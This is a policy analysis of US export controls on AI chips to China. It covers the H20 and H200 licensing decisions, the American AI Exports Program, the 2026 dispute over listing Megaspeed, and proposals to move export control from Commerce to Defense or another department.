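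Alongside the BIS rule, the government introduced a tariff on chips at the same performance levels to collect its 25%, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and the testing requirement brings them through the United States on their way to China.

Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers," according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Critics expect such reasons from Commerce, but these came from the president. In February 2026, Lutnick told Congress that Commerce had worked out the license terms with the State Department. When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to follow the terms, he deferred to Trump, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia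 must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal. This supports Kendler's point about why approval rates can mislead.

### The licenses BIS approved

The best public record of what followed is a set of licensing documents that Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on November 19, 2026. They list the Chinese buyers of the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS approved. According to EconoTimes, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the internet company Tencent each got approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips and, through subsidiaries, 75,000 AMD chips. Alibaba, DiDi and Kuaishou each got approval for 75,000 chips from one of the two suppliers. The repeated figure suggests that BIS capped how many chips each buyer could get from each supplier.

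The low approval rate may partly reflect the limit on China's share of shipments. Under that limit, companies would have to supply at least 6.8 million chips to American customers to ship all 3.4 million chips of the same models that they applied for. Shipping only the approved number would still require supplying about 1.8 million to American customers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) emphasizes that some buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. This is weak evidence that Commerce overrode Defense because, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. The committee's announcement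 does not mention what Defense, State or Energy recommended on any of the applications.

Few of these chips may have reached China. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s there despite having some licenses, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes cites. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had already said in January that China was rejecting the chip.

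### Lutnick's case for selling to China

Lutnick made his main argument on CNBC on July 15, 2025, the day after Nvidia announced the return of the H20. He said China was "more than capable" of building its own chips, so the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could make and keep Chinese companies buying American chips. The aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). The "stack" is the set of chips, software and services that an AI system runs on. Developers who write programs for Nvidia's chips would find it hard to switch to those of Huawei, its main Chinese competitor.

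He also promised that the United States would not sell China its best chips, "not our second best stuff, not even our third best," but only its fourth best. Seven months later he defended the terms for the H200, which BNN Bloomberg described as Nvidia's second most advanced AI chip. The argument about dependence implies no obvious limit on how advanced the chips can be, because a better chip should attract developers more strongly.

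Sacks made a similar case the same day, calling the H20 a "deprecated chip" and saying that American companies needed to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Sacks worked at the White House, so the argument also had support outside Commerce.

Three days later the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected in a letter to Lutnick. The committee reminded him that he had told senators at his confirmation hearing that the United States must stop China from "using our tools to compete with us." It argued that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese companies could make. If so, selling it would increase the computing power available to Chinese AI developers instead of just replacing Chinese chips.

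Estimates of Huawei's output give this objection some support. According to the research firm Rhodium Group, US officials put it at 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while others estimated 700,000 or more after counting chips that Huawei had obtained from Taiwan through front companies. BIS approved more than 700,000 American chips in six months. Lutnick could reply that Huawei will not always be short of chips and that the time to win Chinese developers is before it catches up.

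That reply holds only if China is willing to become dependent, which ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* identified as the strategy's weak point. Chinese leaders found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting, and the government told the country's technology companies to halt H20 orders, according to Tom's Hardware. China was already trying to reduce its use of foreign chips, so the remark probably sped up a policy that would have continued anyway.

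### How the American AI Exports Program works

Outside China, the administration promotes American AI much more directly. Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14320. The order gave Commerce 90 days to set up the program, and the department's International Trade Administration (ITA) launched it on October 21, the day of the deadline, according to the law firm Steptoe.

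From April to June 2026, the International Trade Administration (ITA) invited consortia of companies to propose AI packages that foreign buyers could choose from. Its *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to cover five layers: hardware such as chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for particular uses. An American company must lead the consortium, and companies that China or another "country of concern" owns or controls cannot join. Applicants must name their target markets but do not need a buyer. They must also describe any products, destinations or uses that may raise export control problems.

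ITA received 78 applications. The Secretary of Commerce decides which are in the national interest after consulting the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and the White House science office. There is no scoring formula and no limit on the number of winners. Commerce named the first 33 winners on November 16, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then it had renamed the program American SI Exports, after "super intelligence," the administration's new term for AI. ITA had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, or by about mid-September for those that arrived on the last day.

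Once Commerce has chosen a package, American diplomats can offer it to foreign governments and companies. The consortium may also get help arranging federal financing and faster review of its export license applications. ITA does not promise this support in any particular case, and selection does not guarantee a license.

A consortium that finds a buyer for controlled chips still has to apply to BIS for a license. Faster review could be valuable, since BIS's processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years by early 2026, according to Timura and Toussaint. They also told exporters that linking sales to the goal of spreading American AI might help them obtain licenses that were previously out of reach, including for leading-edge chips.

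### Where Commerce promotes and controls the same chips

Secretary Lutnick oversees both roles. Once he decides that a package is in the national interest, ITA offers it to foreign buyers, and BIS decides whether the chips can be exported. A licensing officer who wants to refuse would be blocking a sale that the Secretary has already endorsed.

This pressure is limited in the program's first phase, because much of the danger in a chip sale depends on who will use the chips, and Lutnick can approve a package before anyone knows that. In a second phase, which opened for applications on November 30, companies can seek support for a single deal with a known buyer, so Lutnick's endorsement would cover nearly the same question as the license.

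Commerce's agreement with Qatar is a more direct example. On November 23, 2026, the department agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 for American companies' data centers there. The Commerce Department (2026) announced the deal as worth tens of billions of dollars to American chipmakers and mentioned the U.S. trade surplus with Qatar. It said BIS would monitor the security terms, which cover physical access, remote access and customer screening. If BIS finds a serious violation, it could have to stop sales that its own department negotiated.

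A different department might find it easier to stop them, but its officials would also hesitate to disrupt the economic agreement Trump made with Qatar in May 2025. Defense, State and Energy also take part in promotion, since Commerce consults them on the export packages.

If BIS moved to the Defense Department, ITA could still sell the packages and ask for quick licenses. The main difference would be that the official refusing a license would no longer work for the Secretary who had endorsed the sale.

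### Is wide adoption a security aim?

The administration would dispute that promotion and control conflict. The 2025 order aims to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide," as CyberScoop quotes it, and to reduce other countries' reliance on technology from America's adversaries. On this view, if American companies do not supply a country's AI systems, Chinese companies will, and China will gain political influence there. The Export Control Reform Act gives this argument some support because it treats American technological leadership as part of national security.

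Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, applied the same reasoning to China, saying in the bureau's announcement that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." The argument is weaker for China, the rival whose AI industry the controls are supposed to slow, than for a friendly country that may become a closer partner by using American AI.

Critics of the program may still support its goal. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use the program as a tool of foreign policy, and they warn against approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. If a country would have bought American chips without help, government support does little for American influence, while quicker licensing leaves officials less time to find problems.

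Derek Scissors, the critic who thinks industry captured BIS, is more worried about chips reaching China through third countries. When Microsoft announced plans to ship 60,000 Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates under "stringent" safeguards, Scissors replied that China would learn whatever it could from them there, according to the Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*. The article was mainly about Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had raised the possibility of eventually selling Nvidia's top chips to China itself, a more permissive position than Lutnick had taken in July.

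### Delays and close calls

Keeping export control at Commerce did not prevent strict chip controls under Biden, or the H20 ban in Trump's first months back in office. But the department's role in promoting trade could still affect decisions that the president leaves to it. The H200 rule contains many of these, such as whether a Chinese buyer's screening is good enough and whether American customers will get their chips first. BIS can check exporters' claims by "any methods it deems appropriate," so it also decides how thoroughly to check them. A department with no interest in sales might check more carefully under the same rule.

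The department also has some freedom over timing. BIS took five weeks to turn Trump's announcement on the H200 into a rule that allowed more sales. By contrast, Lutnick stalled chip restrictions that Trump had approved three times, according to sources quoted in *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). Critics would expect this pattern from a department that favors exports. But the department had restricted the H20 in April 2025 with a simple notice to the companies, so it could act quickly against a major exporter when its leaders wanted to.

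## The 2026 dispute over Megaspeed

Lutnick reportedly stalled chip restrictions on companies suspected of passing Nvidia's chips to China, especially Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says several departments wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it there on November 23, 2026. The case is the best recent evidence of what other departments would have done under the same president and law.

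Much of the story depends on unnamed officials. In the Axios article *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, Caputo and Curi (2026) relied on six "high-level sources" who had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. The Department of Justice (2026) published the official account of the earlier investigation, a joint statement with Commerce, on November 17. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects press reports on the case, including the New York Times's account of Nvidia's contacts with BIS.

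| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation of Megaspeed | Commerce and Justice |
| May–June 2025 | Commerce requests Nvidia's sales records and inspects Megaspeed | Commerce and Justice |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel contacts BIS about the case | An unnamed official |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at Justice's request | Unnamed sources |
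| May and August 2026 | Trump approves action against suspected chip diversion | Unnamed sources |
| November 5, 2026 | Trump approves action a third time | Unnamed sources |
| November 13, 2026 | Bessent says "Commerce has the pen" | Bessent, on television |
| November 15, 2026 | BIS announces a rule on remote access to chips | BIS |
| November 20, 2026 | Bessent says older Nvidia chips need no further limits | Bessent, in public |
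| November 23, 2026 | BIS files the notice that lists Megaspeed | BIS |

### The investigation Commerce began

Commerce investigators opened the case in 2024 after they noticed suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company alongside Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

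According to Public Trust Tracker's summary of a New York Times account, Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS officials about the case in August 2025 and said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The officials declined a meeting and forwarded the emails. Hours later, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book."

The dispute fits poorly with the theory that industry has captured the bureau's staff. The staff found the suspected diversion themselves, demanded records from the country's most valuable chip company and refused to meet its lawyer. But enforcement agents may have different habits from licensing officers, and Derek Scissors's complaint about people trained to favor exports may apply better to the licensing officers.

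Accounts differ on why the department suspended its investigation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) describes a letter to Lutnick from Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, who wrote that the suspension followed Nvidia's outreach and let Megaspeed keep acquiring advanced chips. The New York Times's sources said the Justice Department had asked for the pause because it was running its own criminal inquiry. Democrats are now examining whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

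The order of events alone does not support Cantwell's version, because the pause may have followed the emails without being related to them. Her claim that Megaspeed kept acquiring chips is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's "no sell" list, unless Megaspeed bought them through resellers.

Other parts of the government may have been slow too. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance." According to the joint statement, the Justice Department took over after the June inspection, so Singapore's complaint may concern Justice at least as much as Commerce.

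### Three approvals without a listing

*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites sources who say that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Lutnick and his advisers to act against Megaspeed since the fall of 2025. Other officials repeatedly warned Kessler at meetings of department deputies. In May 2026 Lutnick received a memo on the company's problems, drafted under Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser. It included a warning that Nvidia's chief executive had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The press reported this in early November, which made the dispute over export control public.

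Trump first approved action against suspected chip diversion that May and approved it again in August, according to Caputo and Curi. At a meeting after the May memo, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, "and they were refusing," one source said.

On November 5 Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Lutnick replied that he would look into it. Hegseth, Rubio and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, took Bessent's side. Lutnick then seemed to agree but said he needed to check with the president, so the group went to see Trump that afternoon. In the Oval Office Lutnick warned that the controls "will start a trade war with China." Trump called his adviser Elon Musk, who supported the controls. Trump then told the group, "Let's get it done."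 Outside, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back." The others objected that Trump had already decided.

A Commerce spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the other allegations. Even if her denial is accurate, Lutnick could still have been stalling. CNN also reported the confrontation, citing two people familiar with it, according to *US Treasury Secy Confronts Commerce Secy* (2026). Those two may be among Axios's six sources, so this is not clearly independent confirmation.

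Bessent then gave part of the story on the record, in the CNBC interview where he said that "Commerce has the pen." Lotz reports that Bessent named Treasury, Defense, State and the Trade Representative's office as having favored the listing, and told the interviewer to ask Commerce about "their internal processes." This is the best evidence that the departments disagreed, because it does not depend on anonymous sources. But Bessent had a reason to blame Commerce, since the whole administration was facing questions about why it had not acted.

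The reports are less clear about what Trump approved. Caputo and Curi write that he approved a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting chips, but they don't say that he ordered this particular listing in May or August. If his instructions were that general, an offer to come back with options would be a fairly normal response. Trump also denies having heard in May about the intelligence on Nvidia's chief executive, so it is uncertain how much he knew about Megaspeed then.

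### Who votes on a listing

Commerce chairs the End-User Review Committee, whose other regular members are State, Defense and Energy. Treasury takes part "where appropriate," according to a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2025). A majority can add a company. Removing a company or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, according to FR Tracker's copy of a 2024 rule. Commerce's vote alone therefore cannot block a new listing.

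However, the departments that Bessent named may not have had a majority. The Trade Representative's office has no seat on the committee, and State and Defense hold only two of the four regular votes. If Treasury took part, the three would have had three of five votes. The outcome could therefore have depended on whether Treasury counted as an appropriate member for this case, or on how Energy, which Bessent did not mention, voted.

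The chair has more power over timing than over the result. Only the chair can call a vote, so a chair who expects to lose can delay it, and the other departments cannot appeal until the committee votes. After a vote to add a company, BIS must still publish the notice that puts the listing into effect. Lawmakers have proposed a bill to speed up these decisions.

Neither Bessent nor the sources quoted by Axios explained at what stage Megaspeed's case stalled. Commerce may have held back a formal proposal, or the other departments may never have submitted one because they expected to settle the matter at cabinet level. The committee's rules caused the delay only if Commerce held back a proposal. Otherwise, the departments didn't use the rules and relied on persuading Lutnick and Trump.

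### The listing on November 23

BIS acted 18 days after the Oval Office meeting. It added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*; Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The End-User Review Committee made the decision, according to the notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The listing requires a license for every item subject to Commerce's export rules, with a presumption that applications will be denied.

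The legal reason for the listing was a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not say that any diversion had taken place, and it did not have to prove that any had.

This low standard weakens the most innocent explanation for the delay, that Commerce was waiting for the criminal case. BIS listed Megaspeed while the American and Singaporean investigations were still open, as Liang notes, and no charges had been made public by December 1. Prosecutors sometimes want other agencies to wait so that a suspect does not learn of an investigation, but Megaspeed had known about this one since June 2025, when BIS agents interviewed its chief executive. Prosecutors could have had another reason to want a delay, but Commerce and Justice gave none in their joint statement, which does not mention the Entity List.

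Understaffing does not explain the delay either. BIS has too few people for its licensing work, as its long processing times show, but it completed this listing in under three weeks once the case was in the news.

The harm from the delay is harder to judge. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, according to the joint statement, so the listing probably changed little between the two companies. The listing matters more for other suppliers, which had made no such promise, and for the six related companies if Nvidia's list did not cover them.

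### The rule that Treasury and the National Security Council wrote

Commerce issued a much broader restriction while Megaspeed was still off the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own rules. The release confirms that officials outside the department took over a major export control decision, whether Commerce meant to give credit or avoid blame.

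The rule mainly covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. It took effect on November 19 and makes several changes:

- An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or certain other restricted countries.
- Data centers that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue.
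- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a license because of the risk of diversion.
- Chip designers in countries that need a license for AI chips have fewer ways to get advanced chips made at foreign factories.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, calls the episode "Bessent's Commerce coup" and describes the rule as the bureau's biggest move on technology controls in Trump's second term. The rule came out days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. If Megaspeed had been left alone because Lutnick feared a trade war, the president evidently no longer found that reason convincing.

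Commerce did act on May 31, when it issued guidance against sending Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*. Trump reportedly first approved a crackdown that month, though Axios does not connect the two. Commerce deserves only partial credit, because the guidance closed a potential loophole that the department had created a year before.

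Treasury and the National Security Council, which have no export promotion bureau, also made allowances for business when they wrote the rule. They exempted recommendation systems for online shops and social media, and they let American companies send chips to their own operations in the five diversion-risk countries if those companies file reports. BIS will review license applications for the rented computing power case by case, whereas the H200 rule of January had kept a presumption of denial for data centers that Chinese companies own abroad.

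The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the main provision as "a logical extension of existing controls," so Commerce probably did not need new powers from Congress to close the gap. It could have acted sooner if its leaders or the president had wanted it to.

Commerce will still administer the rule. Its officials will judge the license applications, and the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Rubio currently holds both posts. Although another department can fairly easily write a rule and hand it to BIS, it cannot supervise every license decision made under that rule.

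### Bias at Commerce, Lutnick's views or Trump's indecision

The case that Commerce's trade promotion role biases its export control decisions is stronger here than in most disputes over exports to China. State, Defense and Treasury reportedly wanted a specific restriction that Commerce resisted, though all four departments worked for the same president under the same law. In the disputes over who should license satellites, by contrast, the departments were mostly competing for authority.

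Trade Representative Greer's support for the listing is a problem for this reading, because his office negotiates trade with China and had at least as much reason as Commerce to fear a trade war. Concern for trade evidently did not force anyone to oppose the listing. Lutnick reportedly objected because of possible Chinese retaliation, not lost sales, and a Secretary of State or the Treasury might easily raise the same worry. Treasury Secretary Bessent had himself described the H20 control as a bargaining tool.

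Lutnick's own views explain more of the detail. The sources describe resistance from him and his subordinate Kessler, while the department's investigators had pursued the case. Former employees' complaints to CBS News of "micromanaging" and a failure to act on smuggling evidence also suggest problems in the department's leadership. These employees objected that Commerce had been too lenient, which is the opposite of what staff captured by industry would say, although former employees can have grievances.

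Even so, the case is not enough to fully separate Lutnick's role from his department's. He is the only Secretary of Commerce to have dealt with Megaspeed under Trump, and his job includes promoting the chips that the listing would restrict. The slow listing of YMTC under his predecessor is a poor comparison because there was no sign that other departments were pushing to list the company.

Trump could have ended the dispute at any time. Caputo and Curi report that Lutnick had met him privately to try to change his mind about the export limit. If he succeeded, some of what Bessent's side saw as defiance by Commerce was Trump reversing himself. On November 16, Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it," a mild remark about someone accused of ignoring three presidential decisions. Lutnick was due to travel to China with him that week. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course is most likely,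 partly because fear of Chinese retaliation will keep the administration from committing fully to tight controls.

The delay therefore required Trump's tolerance, but that does not explain why Commerce was the department asking for it. Most plausibly, Lutnick opposed the listing and was able to delay it because he controlled the process, and Trump did not insist on it until the scandal made the delay embarrassing.

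Because Commerce chaired the committee, Lutnick could keep Megaspeed off the list by doing nothing. If Defense or State had been chair, Megaspeed would probably have been listed by the summer of 2026. The chair could have called a vote, and Lutnick would have had to persuade Trump to stop the listing. He might have managed that, given his reported success in private meetings.

The same change would have made less difference to legal chip sales. Bessent said only three days before the listing that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, the Associated Press reported. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and an end to H200 licenses for China, would raise America's computing power from 6 times China's to 12 times in 2027. Bessent supported action on smuggling and remote access, but not on the H200. With Treasury in charge of export control,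 Megaspeed might have lost access to American chips months earlier, but Alibaba and Tencent could still have applied to buy them.

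## Proposals to move export control to Defense or another department

In October 2022, three House Republicans introduced a bill to move dual-use export control from Commerce to the Defense Department. A 2023 plan for the next Republican president suggested moving it to the Office of the US Trade Representative instead.

### The 2022 transfer bill

Jim Banks of Indiana introduced the Prioritizing National Security in Export Controls Act on October 28, 2022, with Robert Wittman of Virginia and Gregory Steube of Florida. The bill would have moved the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), the Pentagon office that reviews export license applications.

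WorldECR's *Commerce 'inept' at reconciling security and trade needs* (2022) quotes the bill's six findings, which stated that Commerce had failed to reconcile national security with promoting exports to high-risk countries. According to them, the department's licensing process had approved almost all requests to sell technology to China, only 70 Chinese parties were on the Entity List, and BIS had not restricted any "foundational" technologies. The bill concluded that BIS had "manifestly been unable to resolve the conflict of interest" between its two jobs.

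The figure of 70 was wrong. According to an article on the legal commentary site JD Supra, written from the exporters' side, Chinese parties filled 185 pages of the Entity List, with three to five names on each page, which implies at least 550 names. The sponsors may have meant the separate Military End-User List, which has about 70 Chinese names and which BIS describes as incomplete.

The article also disputes the sponsors' claim about approvals, noting that BIS approved only 67% of China applications in 2021. But the total used to calculate that percentage includes 1,407 applications that BIS returned without a decision. BIS approved 88% of the applications it decided, so the sponsors were roughly right about the rate, though a high approval rate is weak evidence of leniency.

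None of the findings mentioned the strict controls on AI chips for China that BIS had issued three weeks earlier.

The House referred the bill to the Foreign Affairs, Armed Services and Appropriations committees on the day Banks introduced it, and ProPublica's *H.R.9241* records no later action. No other member signed on, according to The Lobby News' *Prioritizing National Security in Export Controls Act of 2022*. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Prioritizing National Security in Export Controls Act of 2022* lists it as rejected on January 3, 2023, but that is just the day that Congress ended. The bill had little chance because Banks introduced it eleven days before an election, with about two months left in the session. Its failure is therefore almost no evidence about the merits of a transfer.

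### Who would have done what

The *Prioritizing National Security in Export Controls Act of 2022* covered "all authorities" over implementing and enforcing export control, according to Legilist's summary of the bill.

| Task | Under current law | Under the 2022 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | BIS | DTSA |
| Issuing licenses | BIS, with review by Defense, State and Energy | DTSA |
| Investigating violations | BIS | DTSA |
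| Settling disputes between departments | Committees with a Commerce chair | Probably committees with a Defense chair |
| Promoting exports | International Trade Administration (ITA) | ITA |

The change would have mattered most where Commerce can act, or fail to act, without the other departments. A Defense official would have decided whether a product needed a license, and probably when to call a vote on adding a company to the Entity List. The change would have mattered less for license applications for China, because Defense has not formally disputed the approval in most of them.

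It is unclear whether Commerce would still have reviewed applications. If so, it could have argued for sales more freely, because another department would have taken the blame for a bad approval. Exporters would also have kept an advocate inside the government, since the bill would not have changed ITA.

Companies would have had to build new relationships with the office that licenses their exports. DTSA has a division that handles outreach, regulations and dealings with other agencies, according to DTSA's *Export Control Directorate*. That division would presumably have taken on much of BIS's work with exporters, and industry lobbyists would have followed that work to the Pentagon.

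The transfer would also have lowered the rank of the official in charge. BIS has had its own under secretary since the 1980s, while DTSA's charter places it under the Pentagon's under secretary for policy. Export control would again have been a small office under an official with broader responsibilities, this time military instead of commercial.

*Congress Considers Legislation to Shift Export Control Jurisdiction* (2022), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the proposed transfer as a chance to fix some older problems. It argues that Commerce's control list is so detailed that it is out of date on publication and shows adversaries which technologies worry the United States, and that broad exceptions leave officials unaware of many sensitive exports. But DTSA would have inherited the same list and exceptions, and BIS could revise them without a transfer.

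### Money and staff

The bill would have moved only 20% of the funding to DTSA, according to Morgan Lewis. GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, growing by $97 million, so it was probably about $195 million in 2024, and 20% of that is $39 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) shows that the defense-related part of the 2024 budget alone included $35 million for export administration, the division that reviews license applications, and $55 million for enforcement. The transferred money would therefore have covered little beyond licensing.

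BIS was already short-staffed. *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* (Dorsey 2025) reports that its export administration division had 218 employees to review more than 30,000 applications a year. That is about 140 applications per employee, and some employees also do other work.

DTSA could probably have judged the military uses of a product as well as BIS can. It already reviews many of the same applications for the Defense Department, and it also reviews the State Department's weapons licenses. Four of the five divisions in its licensing directorate specialize in particular technologies, and one of them covers semiconductors.

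Enforcement would have been harder because none of the directorate's five divisions investigates crimes, while BIS has agents who make arrests. This gap has probably become more important since 2022, because BIS now wants to expand mainly in enforcement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports a request for $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more agents at home and 40 more officers abroad.

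The bill also barred Commerce's senior executives from moving to DTSA, which partly answers the worry that Commerce's officials would bring their habits with them. But the bar did not appear to cover ordinary licensing officers. If Derek Scissors is right that decades of training made BIS's staff favor exports, many of those staff could have continued licensing exports at the Pentagon.

### Project 2025 and the Trade Representative

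Project 2025, which the Heritage Foundation organized, was a set of plans for a conservative president. In its *Department of Commerce*, Thomas Gilman suggested that the next president consider moving ITA and unspecified "parts" of BIS to the US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements. This move would not have separated promotion from control.

One official would then have been responsible for promoting exports and for at least some of the controls on them, as the Secretary of Commerce is now. The conflict might have worsened, because Gilman would also have given the Trade Representative other programs that support American business abroad, including the Export–Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods. Gilman wanted to reduce duplication, and the chapter also discusses whether many of these programs should exist at all.

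The Trade Representative would also have had a new reason to loosen controls, because they are useful in negotiations. The move would have made deals like the one over Nvidia's H20 chip easier to arrange, though the government made that deal while Commerce ran the controls.

The current Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, reportedly backed the Megaspeed listing, but one case is not a good reason to put his office in charge of export control.

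Gilman did not expect the move to happen. The chapter calls drastic change to Commerce "neither imminent nor likely" and mostly recommends stricter controls inside the existing department. This is a retreat from Heritage's position in the 1980s, when it wanted export control moved out of Commerce. Dorsey, also writing for Heritage, argued in 2025 for protecting BIS's budget.

### After the Megaspeed dispute

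The Megaspeed dispute does not seem to have produced a prominent proposal to move BIS's work to State, Treasury or Defense, at least by early December 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had "the pen" but did not ask for it in the interview Lotz reported. In a letter the Senate Commerce Committee published three days later, Senator Maria Cantwell faulted the department for failing "to enforce its own controls" and told Secretary Howard Lutnick to act. H.R. 8284, a House bill introduced earlier in 2026, would also leave export control at Commerce. The text published by The Lobby News has the Secretary of Commerce oversee technical advisory committees in coordination with State, Defense and Energy.

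Bessent may not have needed the power to write export control rules himself. When the president supports a rule, such as the November rule on remote access to chips, using Commerce's authority is much faster than passing a law to move it.

Some of the complaints about BIS in 2026 would not clearly justify a transfer. In a July letter on the Senate Banking Committee's site, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 9, 2025. It had made 465 additions in 2023. Warren cited press reports about more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks but BIS had not listed. She wrote in one passage that BIS refused to add them and in another that the Trump administration blocked BIS from doing so. Moving the list to another department might help if BIS refused, but if the White House stopped the listings,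 it could have done so at any department.

### State and Treasury as alternatives

The best argument for moving export control to the State Department is its experience. It already licenses most weapons exports, and it has embassy staff who can inspect foreign buyers. It also seems more willing than Defense to refuse a sale on human rights grounds, judging by its concerns about supplying a Chinese buyer listed over Xinjiang.

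State's record is uneven, however. It waived part of its review of firearms exports, and as of 1998 it had never denied a satellite launch license. Advocates of moving export control to State therefore could not count on it to be stricter in general, though it might be stricter about who receives a product.

Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) already keeps lists of foreign people and companies under financial sanctions, so the Entity List would fit there fairly well. Licensing would fit less well, because officials have to judge what a machine or chip can do. BIS's 2027 request includes 38 engineers for licensing and criminal cases. Treasury would have to hire similar specialists or depend on other departments for them.

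Bessent was strict about Megaspeed but not about legal chip sales to China, so a move to Treasury might not have tightened those.

### Defense has its own interests

The Defense Department has at least two reasons to want exports, though supporters of moving export control there tend to assume it has none. Foreign sales help pay for its suppliers' factories, and it wants allies to buy compatible weapons. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026) requests $350 billion beyond the department's $1.1 trillion base budget, partly for "further expansion of the defense industrial base." The department also has a program that designs weapons from the start so that allies can buy them, with a 2026 request of $6.8 million, according to HigherGov's *Defense Exportability Program*.

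Defense does have these interests, but they do not show how it would license chips for China. The weapons program is tiny and involves friendly countries. Concern for suppliers could even lead the department to deny licenses if it wanted scarce chips for its own use.

Defense's past positions are good evidence that it is not reliably strict. It supported moving satellite export controls to Commerce in 1996, supported the sale to the buyer listed over Xinjiang, and let most China licenses through without a formal dispute. This record is better evidence than the claim that arms sales or suppliers' needs would make Defense lenient, which is a prediction.

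Defense was stricter than Commerce on jet engine technology in 1991, and reportedly on Megaspeed. Judging by this record, moving export control to Defense would probably have changed a few important decisions.

### Would licensing become slower?

The JD Supra article surely exaggerated when it predicted that a transfer would "likely bring US exports to a halt" while under way. Morgan Lewis, which was more sympathetic to the bill, notes that licenses cover a statistically insignificant share of the millions of exports each year. A stoppage at the licensing office would hurt the companies that need licenses, but most trade would continue.

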